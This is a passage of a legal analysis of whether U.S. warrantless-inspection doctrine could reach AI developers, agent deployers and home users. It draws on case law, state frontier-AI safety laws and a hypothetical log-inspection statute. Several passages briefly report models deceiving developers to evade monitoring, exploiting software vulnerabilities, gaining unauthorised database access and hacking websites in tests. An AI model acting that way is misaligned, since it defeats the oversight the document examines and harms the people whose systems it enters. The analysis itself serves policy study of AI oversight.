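Vratil found that the scheme would have failed the *Burger* test in any case, partly because inspectors had been able to get administrative warrants since 2012 but had never asked for one. She permanently barred surprise routine inspections of these kennels. Inspections in response to complaints could continue, as could surprise visits to pet shops and breeders.

### Whether a legislature can regulate its way into the exception

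If heavy regulation lowers an owner's expectation of privacy, a legislature that wants to inspect AI companies could first regulate them heavily and then cite that regulation to justify inspecting them without warrants. This seems circular, because businesses would have only as much constitutional protection as the legislature chose to leave them.

Courts have ruled out treating an industry as closely regulated merely because a law orders inspections of it. The majority in *Patel* remarked that Los Angeles had been wise not to argue that the challenged ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated. The Tenth Circuit concludes that judges must disregard the inspection clause when deciding whether an industry is closely regulated, because the clause would otherwise justify itself. It quotes a 2016 decision in which the Third Circuit doubted that the government could lower expectations of privacy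 simply by ordering inspections, particularly in an industry much older than the order. But a legislature can still impose requirements for licences, records and technical standards, and then add an inspection clause. New York did roughly that with junkyards, and the officers entered Burger's yard only three years after the clause passed.

*Biswell* offers a reply to the circularity objection. The gun dealer had less privacy because he chose to enter a regulated trade and accepted a licence knowing the rules. If the owner's choice is the reason, it hardly matters how recently the legislature wrote those rules. That is reasonable for newcomers, but harder to apply to a company that had been training models for years before any such law existed and whose only choice afterwards was whether to stay in business. The government might answer that developers release new models every few months, and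 that each release could count as a new decision to accept the rules.

Notice alone can't be sufficient, though, because a legislature could then open any trade to inspectors by announcing it clearly enough. Under the Kansas statute, kennel operators had clear notice that inspectors would come unannounced, but Vratil still held that the state could not make a yearly licence depend on giving up the right to refuse them.

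Using danger as the test guards better against circularity, because a legislature can't make an industry hazardous by writing rules for it. But judges still give considerable weight to legislatures' views of what is dangerous. The Court in *Biswell* relied on what Congress had found about guns and crime. In *Dewey*, it presumed that quarrying was dangerous because Congress had deliberately put quarries under a law aimed at dangerous industries. A federal AI inspection law would surely include its own findings, and the outcome might depend on whether a judge accepted them or asked for evidence, as Vratil did.

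### What California, New York and Illinois require

By late 2026 three states had passed safety laws for the companies that build the most capable models. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces California's law, which the governor signed in September 2025. The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It mainly addresses "catastrophic risk", the risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

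SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages that risk, and to publish a report with each new model. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any risk assessments of the models it uses internally. It must report critical safety incidents, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Employees who work on these risks have whistleblower protection. The law gives officials no power to inspect. They receive documents that the developer writes, and the Attorney General can sue if these are missing or misleading or if the developer breaks its own framework.

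The final text of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies most of this. Its main addition is a form of registration. The section headed *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. This is the nearest thing to a licence in the California and New York laws. But the statement mostly covers names, addresses, owners and contact details, and a developer does not have to meet any safety standard to file it.

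The RAISE Act's regulator is a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which has a reputation for strict enforcement. Before the act's final text appeared, the law firm Jones Walker told developers to expect examinations about as intense as those the department gives financial firms. The act itself lets the office demand more reports but gives it no right to enter a developer's premises or look inside its systems. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), introduced in May, would have the office set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028.

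Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) adds that the audits begin in 2028 and that incident reports go to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general. A bill summary from BillTrack50 (2026) mentions access requirements among the audit provisions. So an outsider will regularly check the company, which neither of the other states requires. But the outsider is a private auditor whom the developer hires, so Illinois seems to have required inspection without assigning it to government inspectors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the attorney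 general can enforce the act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside check | None required, but the developer must describe its use of outside assessors | Same as California | Yearly independent audit |
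| Largest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Frontier developers

The case for treating frontier developers as closely regulated begins with danger. California's legislature named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible catastrophes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, reports that models have already found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. If a court accepts that the danger is serious, *Dewey* lets it treat the industry as closely regulated despite its short history. Vratil's question about timing also helps the government, because frontier AI was new when California began to regulate it, whereas kennels were not new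 in 1991.

Two other factors from the kennel case support the same conclusion. The state AI laws apply to only a few very large companies, unlike the general business rules in *Barlow's* and *Patel*. Market pressure is also a weaker substitute for inspection of AI developers than it was for Kansas kennels. A dog's owner notices if a trainer mistreats it and can switch trainers, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have been the developer's customers.

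On the other side, AI regulation is still thin in the areas that matter most to courts. The Tenth Circuit asked whether the rules clearly tell people in an industry that officials will inspect them unannounced and without a warrant. SB 53 requires developers to publish and report a great deal, but a developer who read it would reasonably conclude that California had decided against sending inspectors. Singer and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to verify what they claim. Brennan's objection to the junkyard law applies with some force to an industry that writes its own safety rules.

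The comparison with other jurisdictions is even worse for the government. When Burger was decided, many states had laws like the one governing the junkyard; the Tenth Circuit counts 38 besides the junkyard's own. In the kennel case, nine states were too few. Three states have frontier AI laws, and neither California's nor New York's lets officials inspect. A federal law would count for much more than another state or two, but the Senate bill on access for the National Security Agency doesn't give notice to anyone unless it passes.

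The nuclear comparison also proves less than it seems to. In *Dewey*, a case about quarries, the Court used nuclear power as an example of an industry that could qualify without a long history of regulation because of its dangers. But nuclear plants already had federal licences and detailed technical rules by then, so the example doesn't show that danger can make up for a lack of regulation.

A court applying the four factors in December 2026 would therefore probably say that frontier developers are not yet closely regulated. Danger favours the government, and the rules' focus on a narrow industry favours it more weakly, but history and the practice of other jurisdictions count against it. Frontier AI could become closely regulated faster than liquor did. If Congress required a licence to train frontier models, set technical standards for securing and testing them, and created a staff to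 check them regularly, the government would have a good argument within a few years. That argument would be even stronger against a company that entered the business after the law passed.

### Companies that deploy agents

The hospital that buys gloves with an agent, by contrast, has trained no frontier model, so the main duties of SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not apply to it. If using agents were enough to bring a business into the exception, it would soon cover shops, law firms and plumbers, and the government would gain the broad power of warrantless inspection that the Supreme Court refused it in *Barlow's*. The charter-boat decision also supports a narrower reading of the exception. The state laws already separate companies that train frontier models from everyone else, so a court that defined the industry by those statutes would leave the hospital out.

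The case of the rancher's dump truck is the government's best precedent for including deployers. The rancher was not in the haulage business, but he put a heavy vehicle on a public road, and the court cared more about what the truck could do than about why he drove it. A company that gives a capable agent access to the internet might be in a similar position, since the agent can damage strangers' systems whatever the company's main business is. But the rancher's truck was already subject to weight limits, safety standards and a system of inspections, and no comparable body of rules exists yet for agents in general. A legislature could write such rules for a small, dangerous group, such as agents that control power grids or order synthetic DNA, and the people who ran those agents might eventually count as closely regulated.

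Inspectors may have an easier way to reach deployers whose business is already closely regulated, since the business remains so when it hands work to software. If a gun dealer let an agent keep the sales records, an inspector entitled to see those records could presumably still see them, including the agent's entries. The same would apply to an agent that managed a mine's ventilation. This reasoning depends on the gun or mining laws, and would not obviously extend to the agent's other work, such as answering the dealer's personal mail. It may not help much with hospitals either, because court decisions on medical businesses conflict. The Institute for Justice cites a New Jersey ruling that treats medical providers as closely regulated and a Ninth Circuit ruling that refuses to do so for clinics providing abortions.

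### A person running an agent at home

Someone who downloads an open model and uses it to sort her mail on a laptop has the strongest claim to a warrant. She hasn't entered a trade or accepted a licence, so the reasoning in *Biswell* doesn't apply to her. The exception covers commercial property, and *Camara* protected a tenant from an inspection far less intrusive than a search of a computer full of private letters.

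A business run from home can still fall within the warrant exception for closely regulated industries. Johnson argued that the exception never applies to a home, but the Tenth Circuit disagreed, citing cases in which courts had allowed warrantless inspections of a day care in the provider's residence and of a gun dealer's house. Someone who rented out AI agents from a spare bedroom could therefore fall within the exception if that trade ever became closely regulated.

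The government's best argument for extending inspections to private laptops is that a harmful agent is just as harmful there. California's legislature recognized part of this problem when it found in SB 53 that models from smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in the future. But the gun cases suggest that this danger would not justify inspecting people's homes. A rifle is as dangerous in a bedroom as in a shop, yet *Biswell* let inspectors enter a licensed gun dealer's storeroom without giving them any right to enter his customers' homes.

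## What must stand in for the warrant

Even if Congress regulated AI developers as closely as mines, a law authorizing warrantless inspections would still have to meet the three conditions of the *Burger* test. A law can fail that test even in a closely regulated industry. A New York trial judge concluded in 2025 that the law on cannabis inspections did, but an appeals court reversed him in June 2026.

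### The *Burger* test

In the case about Joseph Burger's junkyard, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a warrantless inspection of a closely regulated business is reasonable only if:

1. a substantial government interest lies behind the regulation
2. inspecting without a warrant is necessary to make the regulation work
3. the inspection scheme is certain and regular enough to take the place of a warrant

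New York easily showed a substantial interest. Owners had reported more than 130,000 cars stolen in the state in 1976, with losses above $225 million, and junkyards were the main market for stolen vehicles and parts. The Court also accepted that warrantless inspections were necessary, because stolen parts often pass through a yard quickly and officers need frequent, unannounced visits to find them.

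Under the last condition, the statute must substitute for a warrant. It must notify owners that inspectors will come and for what purpose, and it must limit the time, place and scope of the visit. New York's law let officers inspect only vehicle dismantlers and related businesses, and only during business hours. They could examine only the required records and the vehicles and parts those records covered.

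These limits were fairly weak. The clause did not set how often officers could come. They seem to have picked yards from a list that police detectives had compiled, and the trial record did not show why they chose Burger's that day. The majority still thought the statute restrained the officers enough.

### The mine safety law as a model

The mine safety law in *Dewey* has much stronger safeguards and is a good starting point for an AI inspection law. Its rules largely determine which mines get a visit, which limits inspectors' discretion. Besides the four yearly visits to underground mines and two to surface mines, the U.S. Supreme Court pointed to visits at irregular intervals of 5, 10 or 15 days for mines that give off explosive gas. Operators know roughly how many visits to expect but not the day. Inspectors must also return to mines where they have found violations, and come at once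 if a miner reports a violation or an imminent danger.

The safety standards are all in the statute or in published regulations, and the government must tell operators about any new standard it proposes. When the inspector arrived at Dewey's quarries to check on 25 earlier violations, the company could have looked up every rule he was enforcing. By contrast, the workplace safety law in *Barlow's* let inspectors enter any workplace at "reasonable times" and gave them no criteria for choosing among millions of businesses.

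The mine law also forbids inspectors to force their way in. If an operator refuses entry, the government has to ask a federal court for an order. The operator can then argue that the inspection goes beyond the agency's powers, or ask the judge to protect something unusually private. The Court cited a 1979 case in which inspectors had to keep a mine's trade secrets confidential. Similar protection would matter a great deal to an AI developer, whose weights and training methods may be its most valuable property.

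The hearing protected operators from forced entry, but they could still be fined for insisting on one. The agency's regulations provided for fines for denying entry, and according to Justia, there was a $1,000 penalty in Dewey's own case.

### The hemp shops in New York

The cannabis case involved licensed shops that sold hemp, which is cannabis with too little of the intoxicating compound THC to have much effect. Inspectors from New York's Office of Cannabis Management suspected some of them of selling stronger products. On 16 July 2024 they entered a Manhattan shop with 15 to 20 armed officers and found one clerk. They told him to open a safe, searched the basement and locked cabinets, and took goods that the shop valued at $100,000. They ignored the certificates on the shelves that recorded what the products contained.

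On 13 January 2025, in *Super Smoke N Save LLC v New York State Cannabis Control Bd*, Justice Thomas Marcelle (2025) of the Albany County Supreme Court, a New York trial court, temporarily barred the state from searching the shops without a warrant. He had no doubt that selling hemp and marijuana was closely regulated, and he assumed that the state had a substantial interest and needed warrantless inspections. But the statute did not limit when inspectors could come, what they could search or how much discretion they had, and the agency had cited no regulation that did. He also thought the searches were unreasonable because the officers behaved as if they were looking for contraband rather than checking compliance. He still let the agency carry out ordinary inspections of the sales floor with no more than two inspectors, normally unarmed.

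Other judges disagreed. Fanelli (2025), in *New York's raiding of unlicensed cannabis dispensaries is constitutional, court rules*, reported that Judge Inga O'Neale had upheld the state's inspections in another case. She reasoned that one bad search would not make the whole scheme invalid. On 11 June 2026 five judges of the Appellate Division, Third Department, a mid-level state appeals court, unanimously reversed Marcelle's order. Justice Corcoran (2026), in *Super Smoke N Save LLC v New York State Cannabis Control Bd*, read the statute together with the agency's regulations and found most of the limits that Marcelle had missed:

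- Businesses agree to inspections when they apply for a licence.
- Inspectors may examine specified products, records and related materials, in defined places.
- The agency may not break into locked areas or cabinets, though it can penalise a business for refusing to cooperate.
- City and county inspectors may come only during opening hours.
- The statute lists which products they may seize.

None of these rules fixes how often inspectors may visit, so the scheme is still looser than the mine law. The shops' challenge was also difficult to win because they attacked the law as a whole and so had to show that it could never operate lawfully. The appeals court did not decide whether the raids were reasonable, because the shops had not first used the agency's own hearings. The two sides still disagreed about how many officers came and whether they had turned off the security cameras.

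The shops' lawyer told Bloomberg Law (*NYC Sheriff Can Again Conduct Warrantless Hemp Shop Searches*, 2026) that the ruling "gets the doctrine backwards" by letting the government avoid the Constitution in criminal enforcement. Woislaw (2025), in *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment*, had welcomed Marcelle's decision for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against such searches. He argued that limits on inspectors matter more when they do not need probable cause, because little else restrains them. That argument still applies after the reversal, because the appeals court found the limits in regulations, which an agency can rewrite without going back to the legislature.

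A state AI law might also have to satisfy a stricter test than *Burger*. As Marcelle noted, New York's highest court held in 1992 that the same junkyard clause upheld in *Burger* violated the state constitution because it left officers too much discretion. The hemp shops had relied only on the federal Constitution, so neither court applied the stricter rule.

### Two versions of an inspection law

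The table sets out two versions of a hypothetical federal statute for inspecting agents' activity logs. The tight version assumes Congress has already created a licence for training frontier models, so the companies it covers have a fair chance of counting as closely regulated.

| Clause | Loose version | Tight version |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Any business that develops or uses AI agents | Companies licensed to train frontier models |
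| Purpose | To promote the safe use of AI | To check that the company logs every session, that a person approves each action on a published list, and that monitoring software stays on |
| When | At any reasonable time | Once a quarter, between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., on a working day drawn by lot |
| What | Any material the inspector considers relevant | Logs since the last visit from agents that the company runs for its own work, and the settings that control those agents |
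| Which sessions | The inspector decides | 500 drawn at random, plus any linked to an incident the company has reported |
| Refusal | A crime, with up to six months in jail | The inspector leaves, and the agency asks a federal court for an order. The court can protect trade secrets, and the company faces no penalty before it rules |
| Records | The business must keep adequate records | The company must keep every log for 200 days, and longer if a court case is pending |

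**Interest.** A judge would probably accept the safety purpose in either version. Congress could point to the 2026 incidents that Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, in which unreleased models hacked websites or acted deceptively in tests. The loose version's "who" clause is harder to defend because it covers hospitals that order gloves, and nobody has linked these incidents to them. New York inspected junkyards because stolen cars ended up there. The clause also covers so many businesses that most of them could not qualify as closely regulated.

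**Notice and limits.** "At any reasonable time" is almost the wording that failed in *Barlow's*. Under it, a company could not tell whether to expect an inspector every week or never. Under the tight version, the company knows how many visits to expect, and a lottery picks the day, which keeps it secret without letting an official choose it. The scope clauses differ even more. If an inspector may look at whatever he considers relevant, the statute does not limit him at all, and he could read the pregnant patient's messages at the hospital. The tight version excludes agents that work for customers, so a routine visit would not normally expose what users write. But it would also reveal nothing about how those agents behave, and Congress might decide that this gives up too much.

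The random sample also stops inspectors from targeting an employee or project they dislike, but it can miss rare events. If one session in 10,000 involved a serious violation, a sample of 500 would have about a 5 percent chance of including one. The tight version therefore adds sessions linked to reported incidents, though it still depends on the company to report those incidents.

The refusal clause in the loose version has the same flaw as the Los Angeles hotel ordinance. The tight version follows the mine law but removes the fine for insisting on a hearing. An agency could try to fix the loose version with regulations that set inspection hours, list the records covered and provide a fair procedure for refusals. After the cannabis ruling, that might work in some courts, but a company could reply that Congress had left the agency to set its own limits.

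**Necessity.** Even the tight version has some trouble meeting this requirement, and better drafting does not solve the problem. In *Dewey*, the U.S. Supreme Court deferred to Congress's finding that mine operators could easily hide hazards if warned in advance. But activity logs are more like the hotel registers in *Patel* than like a mine shaft. Los Angeles had argued that hotels would falsify their registers if they had time. According to Justia, the majority answered that the same could be true of any record a business has to keep, and that the police could get warrants without telling the hotel. It would have rejected the ordinance on that ground even if hotels had been closely regulated.

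Requiring companies to keep their logs also undermines the tight version's case for necessity. The junkyard law required records too, but officers could compare the police book with the parts in the yard, and those parts could be gone by the next day. A log that the company must keep for 200 days will still be there after a judge has signed a warrant. The government has a better argument for inspecting settings without a warrant, since a company could turn its monitoring software back on before an expected visit.

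### Warrants without notice

If AI never qualified for the exception, or if the law failed the test, inspectors could still seek administrative warrants, with the tight version's schedule as the neutral plan for issuing them. Inspecting ten licensed developers four times a year would require forty warrants, a small workload for the federal courts.

In *Barlow's*, the government argued that an employer could quickly fix or hide many violations while the inspector went to get a warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that inspectors could get warrants without notice to the employer. The government worried that routinely getting them in advance would strain both the agency and the courts, but the majority doubted that the extra work would be unmanageable.

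The delay in Pocatello shows why an AI agency should get the warrant before its first visit. Barlow turned the inspector away on 11 September 1975. The government waited three months to go to court and got its order on 30 December, 110 days after the refusal. A provider that deleted logs after 72 hours, as Google did under one arrangement in 2024, would by then have lost its logs from the day of the visit. An inspector who arrived with a warrant would avoid that delay, whether or not the company intended to refuse.

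Administrative warrants have limits. In May 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, immigration officials applied for one to enter any locked room at a Texas business, find undocumented workers and investigate whether the business habitually employed them. A federal magistrate judge, Andrew Edison, refused. He held that the request was far too broad and that the search was in substance criminal, since employers can face criminal penalties for such hiring. A federal appeals court had approved a similar warrant in 1981, before those penalties existed. An AI inspector would be more likely to get a warrant to check whether required approvals took place than to search every log for signs of hacking.

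### Demands for documents

An agency can also demand a company's records without entering its premises. In *Patel* the Court allowed this as long as the company has a chance to obtain precompliance review, but it did not prescribe a procedure. Justia notes that review is needed only in the rare cases where the business objects, so most demands would never reach a judge.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is already using this method on AI companies. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, which reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the investigation began in the summer. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each subpoena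 ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. It also reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October and that people at other AI companies received similar demands.

A company that objects to such a demand can get the kind of review that the Los Angeles hotels lacked. It can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the company risks contempt only if it disobeys the court's order.

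When the FTC subpoenas documents, the company's own employees search for them and its lawyers decide which ones match the request. An inspector working under the tight version would instead draw the sessions himself, and might find something that nobody at the company had noticed. But the FTC can question executives under oath about why a log has a gap, which may be more useful than seeing the gap. Its authority is limited to unfair or deceptive conduct that affects consumers. A developer whose internal agent skipped a required approval might not have deceived or harmed any consumer, so Congress would need to give an AI agency a subpoena power tied to its own safety rules.

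### Evidence that a company can delete

Supporters of warrantless inspection can object that these procedures are too slow for digital records, which may be gone by the time a court has heard the company's objections. An engineer can delete a month of logs with one command, whereas a mine owner needs hours to repair a roof support. Software may also delete logs on a schedule, without anybody intending to hide anything.

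A surprise visit doesn't solve this problem either. If a company keeps logs for 72 hours and inspectors come four times a year, they can see at most 12 days of activity a year, or about 3 percent. Inspectors would need a rule requiring the company to keep its logs longer, and *Patel* did not strike down such rules. The tight version sets the period at 200 days because random visits in neighbouring quarters can fall about six months apart. The inspector can then examine the whole period since the last visit, even if a warrant takes a week.

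A preservation order can cover records outside the rule. The majority in *Patel* suggested that an officer who suspected tampering could guard the hotel's register until the hearing. An officer cannot guard a log copied across several data centres, but a judge can order the company not to delete it. Under the Stored Communications Act, officials can already require a provider to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a court order, and for another 90 if they ask again. Such a request does not require the provider to record anything new, and the Act may not cover an operator like the hospital.

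Deliberate destruction of logs is harder to deal with. The junkyard law made it a crime not to produce the records, so an owner gained little by destroying the police book. A retention rule for AI could likewise treat a missing log as a violation, but the penalty would have to be large. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would do little to deter a developer from hiding evidence of a disaster. Federal law offers a stronger deterrent, since destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

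Congress could also make tampering easier to detect by requiring companies to send the agency a daily fingerprint of their logs, a short string of characters computed from the files. An inspector who later read the logs could recompute the fingerprints, which would no longer match if anyone had changed the files. The intrusion would be small because the agency would learn nothing about the logs' contents from the fingerprints. Neither the fingerprints nor a warrantless visit months later would reveal entries that the company had left out before computing them.

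Requiring more records would rule out the contracts without logging that some customers prefer. A hospital that had to keep patients' conversations for 200 days would also have more of them exposed in a break-in. The tight version avoids most of these problems by covering only agents that developers use for their own work.

A delay of minutes could still matter in two situations. The first is when an agent is attacking other people's computers, but officials can then rely on the emergency exception that *Camara* left open and do not need the one for closely regulated industries. The second is when the company has switched off a safeguard and could switch it back on while the inspector waits in reception. Requiring the system to record every change to its settings would help, though someone might disable that record too. But an inspector who arrives with a warrant gives the company no more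 time to restore the safeguard than one who arrives without one.

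## From periodic visits to continuous monitoring of logs

The fourth premise is that the exception for closely regulated industries also covers continuous monitoring of an AI agent's activity log. In the Supreme Court's cases on the exception, the inspectors all left when they had finished, whereas an agency that received a live copy of the log could keep monitoring indefinitely. Under the *Burger* test, a court considers whether a law limits the time, place and scope of an inspection, and a permanent feed has no time limit.

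Federal courts have begun to face the problem in disputes over boats, trucks and hired cars. The case that goes furthest concerns lobsters.

### One reading a minute

Frank Thompson has fished for lobster off the island of Vinalhaven, Maine, for more than 55 years. In March 2022 the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission, through which the coastal states manage shared fisheries, decided to require a GPS tracker on every lobster boat with a federal permit. The federal government can close a state's fishery if the state ignores such a decision, and Maine adopted the rule in September 2023. While the boat is moving, the tracker records its position once a minute, to within 100 metres. At the dock, it records the position once every six hours. The tracker stays on whenever the boat is in the water, even when the owner isn't using it to fish.

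The commission wanted better data for several purposes, including estimating lobster stocks and protecting right whales, which get tangled in fishing lines. Since 2018 it had required lobstermen to report their trips, but those reports located a catch only to within a square about ten nautical miles from north to south. The commission chose one reading a minute because it needed that rate to tell a boat hauling traps from one passing through.

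Thompson and four other lobstermen sued. Maine conceded that the tracking was a search, and the lobstermen conceded that lobstering was a closely regulated industry. The trial judge dismissed the suit but encouraged the lobstermen to appeal. He described the rule as a "constant search" of the whole fleet and thought it would violate the Fourth Amendment without the exception for closely regulated industries.

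Only Thompson appealed. On 18 November 2025 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, ruled against him in *Thompson v. Wilson*. The judges refused to let him withdraw his concession that lobstering is a closely regulated industry, so they assumed that it is. An AI developer would first dispute whether its own industry is closely regulated.

### How a constant search passed the *Burger* test

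Thompson argued that such extensive tracking was unreasonable even if it passed the *Burger* test. The First Circuit answered that, in a closely regulated industry, the test alone determines whether a search is reasonable. The test already accounts for the reduced expectation of privacy, so judges do not weigh privacy again.

Nobody disputed the first condition, a substantial government interest. On the second, Thompson argued that round-the-clock tracking was unnecessary because Maine could take readings less often or track boats only in federal waters. The court replied that the second condition requires only that officials need to search without a warrant. If they do, the method only has to serve the government's interest reasonably, and Thompson's milder alternatives would have been warrantless searches too. The judges also accepted that the data could be skewed if lobstermen reported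 their own movements or switched the trackers on and off.

That reading of "necessary" would help a government that wanted a live feed from AI companies, since it would not have to prove that quarterly visits were inadequate. But the First Circuit easily resolved the rest of the condition because Thompson never argued that Maine could have relied on warrants. An AI developer would make that argument, and could point out that a company can store its logs until a judge signs a warrant.

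The court had more trouble with the third condition, an adequate substitute for a warrant. Lobstermen plainly had notice. The tracker also removed the risk of an inspector singling someone out, because a "mindless" device treats every boat alike. But the judges admitted that a constant search tests *Burger*'s requirement that inspections be limited in time. They upheld it because lobstermen may haul traps at almost any hour, subject to seasonal and weekend restrictions, so a tracker that ran only during business hours would miss much of the fishing. The search was also limited in scope, since the trackers send only time and position and "do not record and report everything done aboard the vessel".

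### Family trips and trespass

Thompson also uses his boat for family day trips and for taking islanders to the mainland in emergencies, and the tracker records those journeys too. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Garrison, Gilliam and colleagues asked the Supreme Court to hear his case partly for this reason. They relied on a 1985 Ninth Circuit decision that limited inspections of day care in private homes to the hours when children were present and the rooms the children used. They argued that a boat, like the home, becomes private property again after hours.

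Their other objection was trespass. Maine had made Thompson keep a government tracking device on his property, much as the police had attached one to a suspect's car in *Jones*. The closely regulated exception rests on owners having less privacy, and it is not obvious why less privacy should also mean a weaker right to keep objects off one's boat. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supported Thompson, went further and argued that the installation was a seizure, which an exception for searches could not excuse.

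Frey, Wright and Dafoe, in *Brief in Opposition*, replied for Maine that the word "trespass" does not appear in Thompson's briefs to the First Circuit. They also argued that *Jones* helps a court decide whether a search took place, which Maine had admitted, and that *Burger* then determines whether the search was reasonable. This is probably right under current law, and the Tenth Circuit had rejected a similar trespass argument in the Kansas kennel case. On private use, Maine answered that officials may stop and board a vessel at sea at any time to check its documents, but may not do the same to a home. That answer works for boats but does not extend to AI, because officials have no similar long-standing power to inspect servers.

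Maine also stressed that it protects the data. Frey and colleagues explain that the readings go to a database shared by the Atlantic fisheries authorities and that state law forbids disclosures identifying a person or vessel. Courthouse News reports that a lawyer for the interstate commission told the judges at the hearing that only aggregate data is kept and that the police could not use it to follow an individual. The two accounts are somewhat inconsistent, since Maine would have little need for a rule against identifying boats if the records could not identify them.

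The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 5 October 2026. ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026) reports that Thompson's lawyers estimate some 1,200 Maine permit holders can now be tracked. Such a refusal sets no precedent and does not mean that the justices agreed with the First Circuit, whose ruling binds only the federal trial courts in its own region. It therefore leaves open the objection that the Manhattan Institute, another think tank, put to the justices, which was that *Burger* permits "warrantless inspections, not warrantless surveillance".

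### Charter boats and trucks

The tracking rule for charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico had already failed in court. The federal fisheries service wanted these boats, which carry paying anglers, to send their position at least once an hour, every day of the year. According to Justia's *Mexican Gulf v. U.S. Dept. of Comm* (2023), owners had to pay for the equipment, and the rule covered personal trips as well as commercial ones. The Fifth Circuit noted that owners also had to let the Coast Guard see the data.

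The court struck the rule down in *Mexican Gulf Fishing Co. v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2023), but mainly on administrative grounds. It held that the fisheries statute did not authorise the tracking and that the agency had not properly addressed the privacy objections or weighed the costs against the benefits. NCLA, the legal group that represented more than 1,300 boat owners, quotes the judges as also saying that the government "very likely violated the Fourth Amendment". Since the other grounds were enough to decide the case, a court elsewhere could treat this as a strong opinion rather than a holding.

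A federal rule requiring electronic logs of truck drivers' hours survived a Fourth Amendment challenge. Commercial drivers may work only a limited number of hours, and they used to record them in paper logs that were easy to falsify. The rule, issued in 2015, replaced the paper with a device connected to the engine, which automatically records driving time and, about once an hour on the road, the truck's position. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. U.S. Department of Transportation* (2016), the Seventh Circuit did not decide whether the device itself carries out a search. It held that inspecting the recorded data would be lawful either way, because trucking is closely regulated and the rule met the *Burger* test.

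The truck rule also intrudes less than Maine's in two ways. When a driver uses the truck for personal travel, the device records its position to within about ten miles instead of one. The trucking company also keeps the records itself for six months, and inspectors see them only when they ask, at the roadside or in an audit.

### New York's monthly trip records

New York City once used the same arrangement for hired cars. From 1997 until 2014, companies that dispatched black cars and limousines kept trip records for six months, and inspectors could examine the records during business hours. Since then, the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission has required the companies to send in their records regularly. Under the current rules, monthly reports list the driver, the vehicle, and the time and place of every pickup and drop-off, but not passengers' names. A company that fails to report risks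 fines and suspension of its licence.

The car service Wheely sued New York City over its trip-reporting rules in February 2026, shortly before it began carrying passengers there. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the city on 10 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026). She accepted that Wheely had an interest in keeping its trip data confidential, but held that the industry was closely regulated and that the rules passed the *Burger* test. She added that Wheely could obtain precompliance review by suing the city in state court.

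In *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants*, Bershteyn, Drylewski and colleagues (2026) argue in Wheely's appeal that the state lawsuit is no help because a company can bring it only after refusing to report and running up fines. They also note that members of Congress had complained since 1935 about exhausted truck drivers working 18 to 20 hours a day, whereas New York's own commission conceded that "almost all" its hired-car drivers do not work excessive hours. Even if tiredness were a problem, they argue, the city could check for it from the length of each driver's shifts without learning where the passengers went. According to Spear's, the city says it needs the trip logs to enforce its rules on driver fatigue and passenger safety.

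The argument about shifts resembles Thompson's argument about slower readings. If the Second Circuit, which is hearing Wheely's appeal, reads "necessary" as the First Circuit did, it will matter little that the city could have managed with less data. If it reads the word more strictly, the two courts will disagree on the most important question for continuous monitoring of AI.

The most useful part of Wheely's case is its evidence about what later happened to the data, though this comes from one party's lawyers. Bershteyn and colleagues cite evidence that the commission has received nearly 8,000 public-records requests for location data since 2015 and released at least some data in response to every one. It also passed trip data to other government bodies 42 times, 13 of them without a subpoena or warrant. A city official testified that she had withheld precise locations from the public since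 2021, but Wheely disputes that the city's written policy requires this. Leaving out names is weak protection because a pickup outside someone's house at the same time every morning is enough to identify the passenger.

A temporary order exempted Wheely from the rules starting on 23 April, but on 28 May the appeals court refused to suspend them for the rest of the case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Wheely in July, lists the appeal as pending, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December.

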